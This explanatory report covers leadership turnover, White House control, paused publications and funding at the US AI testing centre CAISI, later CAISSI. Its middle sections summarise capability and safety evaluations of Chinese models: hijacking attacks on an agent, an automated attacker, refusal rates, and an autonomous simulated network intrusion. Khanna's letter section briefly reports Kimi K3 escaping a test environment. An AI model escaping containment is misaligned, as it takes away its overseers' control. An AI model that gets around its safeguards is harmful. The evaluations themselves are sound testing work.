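Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote in March that another acting leader at NIST, the head of its program for small manufacturers, reportedly held at least three jobs and spent two days a week in the program's offices. Duckworth blamed poor oversight for delays averaging 84 days in processing the program's awards. The comparison with CAISI is imperfect, because NIST was also withholding money from the program and the administration wanted to close it. But the case does show that temporary arrangements at NIST can last a long time, since the program and the office above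 it had gone nearly two years without permanent leaders.

The White House was apparently not satisfied with CAISI's access, despite the shorter chain of command. In October a White House official complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported, and by November some of the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. The problems may have begun before Raman arrived, but they continued while he held both jobs.

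### The search for a permanent director

Senators asked Raman about the vacancy before he had either job. In her written questions, Cantwell pointed out that CAISI had no permanent director and asked him to commit to getting one. He replied that it was "premature to discuss specific personnel actions" before he had talked to the department and Lutnick. He gave Duckworth nearly the same answer about the manufacturing program. The department then chose Burns and Fall in April, before the Senate confirmed Raman.

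By 20 July, Raman had reportedly spent several weeks reviewing candidates, and he may have started before he was sworn in. Purdue University's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* says his new appointment took effect on 1 June, and the House Science Committee's paper cites a NIST staff page about him dated 2 June. If he was already working at NIST in some capacity, the search could have begun in early June, when Fall had been director for about six weeks.

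The department forecast an announcement "in the coming weeks", but none came in that time. Khanna repeated the forecast in mid-August and asked for answers by 1 September. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent leader. No appointment seems to have followed by early December, and no candidate has been publicly named. Among the office's publicly known leaders, only Elizabeth Kelly has served longer than Raman.

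The department has not explained the delay. Good candidates may have turned the job down after seeing what happened to Burns, or the department may have decided that the arrangement works well enough. Giving one official several jobs is not unusual in this administration. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became AI czar in October. In late November he was also about to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office while the nominee to lead it awaited a Senate vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

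The job has also become harder to describe to a candidate. In April, the director ran a small office and reported to the head of NIST. By November, a candidate could reasonably have asked whether the office's senior staff would work for the new director or for the White House.

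## Which other Trump administration AI officials left in 2026?

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two best-known AI advisers in the White House, left in the months before Fall resigned. Including Burns and Fall, four officials left between March and July, so reporters were right to describe a wider turnover. By late November the administration's cyber director and chief of staff, who had both handled a good deal of AI policy, had also left. The departures do not seem to have had a single cause.

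### Who counts as an AI official

A reasonable rule is to count officials whose main work was AI policy, testing AI models or controlling access to them. Sacks, Krishnan and Fall meet this rule, as does Burns if he took up the job. The other five people in the table had jobs that involved AI but were mainly about something else.

| Name | Post | Dates | Stated reason | Reported reason | Successor |
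|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto czar | January 2025 to March 2026 | Reached the limit on his working days | Same | Nobody until Jay Clayton in October |
| Collin Burns | CAISI director | Four days in April 2026 | Department wanted a "different direction" | White House objected to his past at Anthropic | Chris Fall |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | January 2025 to June 2026 | None | None | None announced at the time |
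| Chris Fall | CAISI director | April to July 2026 | None | Job was always temporary | Arvind Raman (acting) |
| Elizabeth Cannon | Head of a Commerce office on foreign technology | Until February 2026 | None | Pushed out | Political appointee planned |
| Alexandra Seymour | Policy official, Office of the National Cyber Director | Until about May 2026 | None | None | None reported |
| Thomas Lind | Head of policy, Office of the National Cyber Director | Until June 2026 | None | None | None reported |
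| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | August 2025 to November 2026 | None | Disputed: left by choice or pushed out | Kirsten Davies (acting), then Clayton temporarily |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | January 2025 to November 2026 | Move to Trump's political operation | None | Stephen Miller |

In July, 张 counted Fall as the third AI official to leave the administration that year, after Sacks and Burns. Fall was actually the fourth, because 张 omitted Krishnan. 张 also wrote that the officials' tenures kept getting shorter, but Fall lasted about three months, while Burns, who left before him, lasted four days.

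### David Sacks

When Trump chose Sacks as czar in December 2024, he said Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and cryptocurrency, industries Sacks had invested in. Lai and Lowenkron described him as close to Vice President JD Vance and as one of Trump's most prominent supporters in Silicon Valley, where he had raised money for the campaign. Sacks had no agency to run as czar, so his influence depended on Trump listening to him, which Trump often did.

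Sacks favored light regulation of AI. The Information described him at Trump's side in the Oval Office as the president signed an order rolling back Biden's approach to AI. Trump asked whether the order would put the country at the forefront, and Sacks said it would. While Sacks was czar, the administration also loosened Biden's restrictions on shipping AI chips to China, and in his last full week it published a national policy framework for AI.

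On 26 March 2026, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a part-time or temporary role. Bose explained for Reuters that such employees may work no more than 130 days in a twelve-month period. Because the limit applies to days worked, Sacks could hold the post for about fourteen months without breaking it.

The limit of 130 days a year is a believable but incomplete explanation for why he gave up the role. It allows about two and a half days a week, and running AI policy for the White House could easily take more. But he could have worked fewer days, or stopped for a few months until his earlier days no longer counted. The White House could also have made him a regular employee, though he would then have faced stricter ethics rules and might have had to leave Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He may have decided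 that the job was no longer worth the trouble.

Bose also mentioned that Sacks had said earlier in March that the United States should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran. Prominent people in the administration rarely said such things in public. Bose did not say that the remark cost Sacks his job, and the White House still made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology the day before he announced he was leaving.

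Reports conflicted on whether Sacks would keep his duties as czar after that appointment. A senior White House adviser said he would, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. An administration official then confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that he would not. The second account is more reliable because it matches what Sacks said. The adviser may have meant that Sacks would keep advising on AI, which he did.

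The council is an advisory committee of outside experts whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Sacks co-chairs it with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Sacks told Bloomberg that the council would let him make recommendations on technologies beyond AI. Trump had already said in December 2024 that Sacks would lead the council as well as serve as czar.

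Sacks kept much of his influence. In July, Transformer still listed him among the people the president listens to. He also had an ally in the White House, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with him on overriding state AI laws.

However, the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were far from the policy he had supported. A czar who came in every day might have had a better chance of stopping them, or at least of putting one official in charge of them.

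### Sriram Krishnan

Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had worked on AI policy in the White House since the start of Trump's second term. On 6 June he announced on X that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, but wrote that he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI, The Jerusalem Post reported. The White House had not named a successor when The American Bazaar covered his departure.

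PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* cites a Bloomberg report that Krishnan would stay on as an adviser. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* says he meant to start an outside institution to influence AI policy.

The Next Web also credits Krishnan with helping to broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so he probably helped with CAISI's May agreements. If so, within about three weeks CAISI lost both its director and someone in the White House who had helped it get access to models.

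Krishnan announced his resignation six days before the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so he was not resigning in protest at them. He could have disliked the executive order that Trump had signed four days before the announcement, or the president's interest in having the government take stakes in AI companies, but there is no evidence that either motivated him.

### Elizabeth Cannon

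Cannon ran the Commerce Department's office for Information and Communications Technology and Services, which investigates supply-chain threats from foreign adversaries. Its best-known rule effectively barred Chinese passenger cars from the American market. She resigned in January. *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the administration had pushed her out, would have reassigned her if she had stayed, and wanted a political appointee in the post. The department had recently dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones.

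The Bureau of Industry and Security, which contains the office, said only that "recent staffing changes" would strengthen it. Cannon worked on the security of foreign technology. Her office's documented work was on cars, trucks and drones, though it could in principle have looked at Chinese AI software. Her work was part of the administration's China policy, and its connection to AI is too weak to count her as an AI official.

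### The White House cyber office

It is harder to say whether staff at the Office of the National Cyber Director count as AI officials. The office mainly works on cybersecurity, but by mid-2026 that had become difficult to separate from AI. It reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

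It lost two policy officials at about the time of the order. Nextgov's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) reported in May, citing two people, that Alexandra Seymour, a policy deputy, was planning to leave within a week. Thomas Lind, head of policy and senior adviser to the director, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, according to Axios, which wrote that his exit further depleted the administration's technical expertise. The four-month gap makes it hard to say whether he left to join OpenAI.

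Their boss, Sean Cairncross, followed on 19 November. Two sources told Axios that he left amicably. They said he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. But two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed him out, and one said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials" for the job. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) reports both accounts and adds that a White House official told The Hill that Cairncross had been let go with Trump's support.

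The complaint about Cairncross's credentials does not explain the timing of his departure. He had already been a Republican Party executive and the head of a foreign aid agency when the Senate confirmed him in 2025. Since then, Susie Wiles, whom colleagues saw as close to him, had left the White House. Outages had also just hit banks, air traffic control, Microsoft's email service and an internal NSA network, although officials denied that a cyberattack was to blame. Cameron and Volz (2026), in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*, also reported that he seemed less and less involved in discussions of AI safety, especially after Trump appointed Clayton. He had already been quarreling in June with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was too slow to respond to AI, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering.

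Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting cyber director. On the day Cairncross left, Trump's nominee to run CISA, the civilian cyber agency, refused to say who had won the 2020 election when senators asked. Two senators then said they would hold up the nomination (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). CISA helps lead the model testing that Trump ordered in June, so the delay affected AI policy too.

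### Who gained authority

At first, nobody replaced Sacks. In June, Axios described an AI team "taking shape on the fly," with influence spread among Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Baasch. Lutnick gained the most influence that month. People in the administration had thought him unreliable, but at the G7 summit he led talks on access to advanced models and stood beside Trump at the press conference. Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but one source told Axios that the private sector trusted him as "a sober actor."

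After Wiles left, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, which would mean she took over at about the time Sacks left. This may overstate her influence, because in June she was one of several people competing for it. But Trump's executive order took the voluntary approach she reportedly favored, and by the time she left, officials from many departments were coordinating their AI work through her.

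On Sunday 4 October, Trump gave the coordinating job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Duster (2026) called Clayton the new "AI czar" in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Sacks had held the same title, but the job had changed. Clayton leads a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which reflects Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence." Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

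*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of them works for the Commerce Department. The announcement came a few days after AI executives visited the White House and, according to Trump, signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

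Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been intelligence director only since 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Sacks knew the AI industry far better, but Clayton already oversaw the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. His appointment therefore strengthened the officials who wanted those agencies to lead on testing, whether or not Trump intended that.

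The task force was to report to Trump and Wiles, but Wiles left five weeks later. Trump announced on 6 November that Miller would replace her, and she moved to his political operation (WFTV, *Susie Wiles, Chief of Staff to leave White House*, 2026). *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) connected the change with Iran and immigration, on which Miller takes a harder line. AI does not seem to have been the reason, but her departure probably mattered more for AI policy than Krishnan's or Fall's. Clayton was the obvious person to take over her coordinating work, and by late November he was also due to run the cyber office temporarily.

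### Did the departures share a cause?

There is little evidence that Sacks, Krishnan and Fall left because powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos upended the administration's light-touch policy. Sacks left twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Krishnan left after the announcement, but he has not said that he disagreed with the new policy. Fall is not known to have supported the old one.

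Hostility to Anthropic is the most likely reason for Burns's removal, but nobody has linked it to the other departures. Some of the departures are connected in smaller ways. Sacks and Krishnan had worked closely together, so Krishnan may have found the job less attractive with Sacks gone. Cairncross lost a likely protector when Wiles left.

Several of these jobs were also easy to leave or end. Sacks was a temporary employee, Fall's appointment was reportedly temporary, and the czar, Krishnan and the CAISI director did not need Senate confirmation. This would help explain how the departures could come so quickly, but not why any particular person left.

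The outlets that called the turnover high did not compare it with departure rates at other federal offices. Political appointees in any administration often stay only about two years. Sacks served about fourteen months, Cairncross fifteen and Krishnan seventeen, which is somewhat short but not extraordinary. The turnover among CAISI directors is much more unusual. Burns and Fall together served about three months, while Elizabeth Kelly served almost a year.

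The czar's title was vacant for just over six months, from late March to early October, and the whole dispute over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 took place in that time.

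## What has happened to CAISI since Fall left?

Since Fall left, CAISI has kept testing models and has published some results, but the White House has taken more control of the office, which is now called CAISSI. Only the name change happened entirely after he resigned. The pause on public reports, the White House's role in managing the office and, apparently, the loss of published results on Chinese censorship all began earlier.

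### The pause on public reports

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's 9 June report. The administration was increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI had to stop publishing, but it could still test models and share the results inside the government. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

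Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. But even before the pause, CAISI had published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations. Officials could have asked it to leave dangerous details out of those few.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter published by his office. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role in testing, but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible." He argued that published results help outside researchers build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

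Three weeks later CAISI published another report on a Chinese model. Budd's letter may have helped get it published, or the pause may never have covered Chinese models. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department seems to have explained why it came out.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, three days before Fall resigned. The full version, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day.

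CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
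| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school math problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models did about equally well in mathematics and science because those tests have become too easy to separate them. The American models were well ahead in hacking and on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

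CAISI combined such scores using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. This places models on a common scale even if they did not all take the same tests. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out.

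Z.ai had made a bolder claim about its model's programming ability, placing GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on. Companies choosing a model have good reason to want a check like this, but they can use it only if CAISI publishes the result.

The security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 when it acted as an agent, and it resisted attacks that CAISI's automated attacker designed for it longer than other open-weight models did. It also refused most requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks with no obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.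 CAISI scored how readily the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result does not show how much the model could help somebody make a weapon.

Safeguards also matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own computers can remove them. CAISI therefore treated its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

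### The assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, three days after the news of Fall's resignation, and updated it on 12 August. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July, according to the assessment, so the two institutes must have done much of the testing around the time that CAISI changed directors.

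The evaluators had less access to Moonshot's model than CAISI had to GLM-5.2. Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until 27 July, and the way the model was hosted limited the evaluators to a small set of hacking tests. UK AISI had planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out. The early joint assessment gave officials some evidence while they argued about whether to restrict Chinese models.

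On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same test a week earlier, so small differences between scores probably do not mean much. Kimi K3 and the best American models differed more clearly on the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

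The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network on its own if told to and given initial access. They said the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the simulated network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route through the network existed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack.

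These results justified some concern about Kimi K3 but provided little evidence that it had caught up with the best American models in hacking. The assessment did not test ordinary programming, where Kimi K3 had reportedly beaten those models at some tasks.

### Has the center stopped publishing?

The center has continued to publish, although the Associated Press wrote on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that it "has stopped publishing its research," which is wrong if taken literally. By then the center had published the two July assessments, and NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. After the renaming, the center published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while companies train or test AI models. On 24 November, it released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

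Later in the same story, the Associated Press made a narrower, more defensible claim, that the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. Every model that has had its own item on NIST's list since June is Chinese. Nothing comparable has appeared about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, although CAISI tested both during a public argument about whether they were safe to release.

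However, the center had rarely published full reports on American models even before the pause. The most recent one on NIST's list seems to be from a joint test with UK AISI during the Biden administration. The main effect of the pause was probably to keep CAISI from publishing more than it had before. By May, it had agreements with five leading American developers, and Mythos had made many more people interested in CAISI's findings, so it might have begun to publish more that summer if officials had let it.

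CAISI could still publish some results for American models as comparisons. Its GLM-5.2 assessment includes hacking scores even for Mythos Preview. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. The officials who ordered the pause therefore either did not object to publishing such scores or did not enforce the order strictly.

Nobody seems to have announced that the pause is over, although it was meant to be temporary and officials finished their testing framework in early August.

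### The missing results on censorship

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish the results of its checks for Communist Party positions in Chinese models "as appropriate," and at first it did. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones and warned that censorship in DeepSeek's answers could pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security, according to NIST. CAISI also published censorship scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested that November.

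CAISI then stopped covering censorship in its reports. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models, in an evaluation published on 1 May. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) lists the areas CAISI tested as hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking.

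If the May evaluation also left out censorship, CAISI made the change before the June pause and well before Fall resigned. CAISI evaluated the model in April, so Burns and Fall probably had little to do with designing the tests.

CAISI has not explained the omission. Lack of time might account for it for Kimi K3, which the testers assessed within a week. That explanation is less convincing for GLM-5.2, which CAISI spent about three weeks on and tested in subjects ranging from school mathematics to biology. CAISI may still be testing for censorship and keeping the results inside the government. The plan's phrase "as appropriate" gives officials room to withhold them.

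### Khanna's letter

Representative Ro Khanna complained about the missing results in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. The letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites South China Morning Post reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing on the subject. Khanna argued that this left the government less able to respond to propaganda from Chinese models, which were improving quickly.

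Khanna asked about the two directors, the deleted web page, the blocked reports and the vacancy. He also asked how the Commerce Department would respond to Kimi K3's security problems and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models. This question was partly about the model's escape from a test environment in August. Outside researchers were running that test, so the incident is better evidence about the model than about CAISI. The department would have difficulty preventing such incidents, because it can test a Chinese model and warn people about it but has no authority over how Moonshot trains one.

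Khanna wrote that some experts put China only three to six months behind the United States. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are within that range, but its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is not.

Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, disinformation and censorship. This is the easiest question to answer, because Lutnick would only have to say whether CAISI intended to follow the president's plan. Lutnick may have replied privately, but no reply seems to have become public by early December, three months after Khanna's deadline. Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, could not force Lutnick to answer while Republicans controlled the House.

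Budd and Khanna belong to different parties and had different concerns, but both wanted CAISI to publish more about Chinese models. Reports on Chinese models are also the kind the administration has been most willing to let CAISI publish, apart from the results on censorship.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress. The next day, NIST revised its main web page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

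CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and news reports were using the new name by 12 October. The wording was probably chosen to keep the abbreviation almost the same, since changing only "AI" to "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation.

NIST gives the renamed center, CAISSI, the same six tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025. One of them covers "malign foreign influence," so CAISSI still has reason to test Chinese models for propaganda. NIST has not added a task connected with the June executive order. The list mentions the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy only as one of several bodies CAISSI should coordinate with, although the head of that office had by then reportedly been helping to run the center for months.

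Observers disagree about the new term, "super intelligence." Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended it in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, when the organization renamed its AI program. He argued that "artificial intelligence" is too broad because it covers everything from language models to chess engines and spam filters. He reserves "super intelligence" for persistent agents that pursue goals and outperform human experts in several ways.

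Trump's order does not make this useful distinction. If agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" everywhere, the new term will apply even to spam filters. CAISSI's mission now covers "commercial SI systems" instead of commercial AI systems. Under Hammond's definition, this would exclude many ordinary models that the center might want to test, though the center presumably does not read it that way. But an office that writes standards needs precise terms, and its new name includes a term that people outside the government use differently.

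### Who runs the center?

The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither outlet named the officials. A White House official said that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

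A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross, in about April, to help manage the center, though the official had some reason to describe White House involvement as Lutnick's idea. Burns was removed at about the same time, and the reported date is too vague to show which came first. If Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to run CAISI when the department hired Burns, it is surprising that the White House objected to him only after he had started. Lutnick may instead have invited them after the quarrel over Burns, to avoid another one.

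When Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing in June, Lutnick had apparently given him a share in running it, so he was not simply an official from another agency interfering in its work. The arrangement may also be why Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only sent a copy to Lutnick, though Budd could have chosen them because of their other roles in AI policy.

Kratsios and Cairncross led the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so CAISI had a more direct route to that decision than its place on the organization chart suggests. There is still no public evidence that either man used CAISI's findings in making the request. Transformer, which in the summer described CAISI as sidelined, did not mention the arrangement.

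By November the move had apparently taken a looser form. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The AP did not report which office it was or whether anyone had physically moved. This could be the October plan in practice or a smaller first step by the administration. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about CAISSI.

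Raman is still officially in charge, so an employee who gets conflicting instructions from Raman and the White House may have no clear rule about which to follow.

The arrangement became even less certain when Cairncross left in November. Clayton might take over his part in managing CAISSI along with the cyber office. No one seems to have announced this by 6 December, and there is no public confirmation that the three officials have moved.

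### Is it good for CAISSI to be closer to the White House?

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public.

The June pause makes this fear more credible, since a White House official had already kept the center's findings from the public. The pause is weaker evidence that he did so to help the industry, because the stated concern was misuse of the models, and OpenAI, one of the companies with the most to lose from a bad report, wanted a stronger CAISI. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result.

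CAISI's publication record is a better reason for concern. Since June, it has published reports in which Chinese models trail American ones and have weak safeguards, but no comparable report on the American models' safeguards. One innocent explanation is that CAISI can download an open-weight model and publish whatever it finds, while American companies share their models in confidence. But a White House that wanted to promote American AI would probably publish much the same reports.

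A closer relationship could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Its main weakness in June was that officials did not have to listen to it, and they would find it harder to ignore a tester who works alongside them. Britain's experience provides some support for this. Transformer noted that UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute appears to have more influence in its government than CAISI has in Washington. UK AISI still publishes comparisons of models, so access to political leaders evidently does not have to make an institute less open.

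The argument about money is weaker. UK AISI has about six to eight times as much money as CAISI, according to figures from Transformer and the Associated Press, and Congress has to approve most of the money CAISI would need to close the gap. The administration had also proposed a larger budget for CAISI before anyone reported plans to move its staff.

The influence is not yet visible in public. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the leading AI companies were following the voluntary safety pact that Trump had asked them to adopt in September. CAISI is an obvious candidate for the job because it already has agreements to test several of those companies' models.

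## What would make the agency steadier?

Two bills in Congress would give the agency a legal basis and more money, but its director would still be as easy to dismiss as Collin Burns was in April 2026. Other proposals would put the testers outside the government. That would protect them better from the White House, though it could give AI companies too much influence over them.

### Money and staff

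CAISI's 2026 budget is usually given as $10 million or about $15 million, and both figures are right, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the Associated Press used that figure in its November story, carried by ABC News. Transformer reached the higher figure by adding half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mostly pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, because it runs out and agencies generally have to repay at least part of what they borrow.

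The loan also explains most of the disagreement about how CAISI's funding compares with UK AISI's. The Associated Press reported that the British institute had about eight times as much money, and Transformer said almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two outlets probably used similar figures for the British budget.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, yet it still has more money per employee to spend on salaries, computing power or outside research. It has no regulatory powers either, but it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its findings reach regulators. Its influence does not seem to depend on steady leadership. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, and the institute's funding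 and contacts apparently allow it to manage with a temporary head.

Few people in Washington openly dispute that CAISI needs more money. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. Babin suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the increases his colleagues were proposing might be too small.

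Money alone would not solve the hiring problem. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum salary for most government workers. Senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

A larger budget would not have protected Burns, and probably would not have kept Chris Fall from resigning. It might have helped OpenAI, which waited about two weeks in the summer to release GPT-5.6 more widely while CAISI tested the model. With more testers, CAISI might have finished sooner. Extra testers could have done little for Anthropic in June, when officials acted within hours.

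### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte introduced this bill on 18 June, six days after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. His cosponsors included Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). A week later the House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0, as its *Full Committee Markup* shows.

The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a revised text that would keep the office in NIST and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would be the office's fourth name and would restore its old abbreviation. If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the office or rewrite its main duties with a press release. Testing of American models would remain voluntary, and the director would have no power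 to make or enforce rules.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more."

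The commerce secretary could also hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms and pay them up to the vice president's salary. This would help with recruitment, though senior researchers at AI companies earn more. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that one too. The law would expire after five years.

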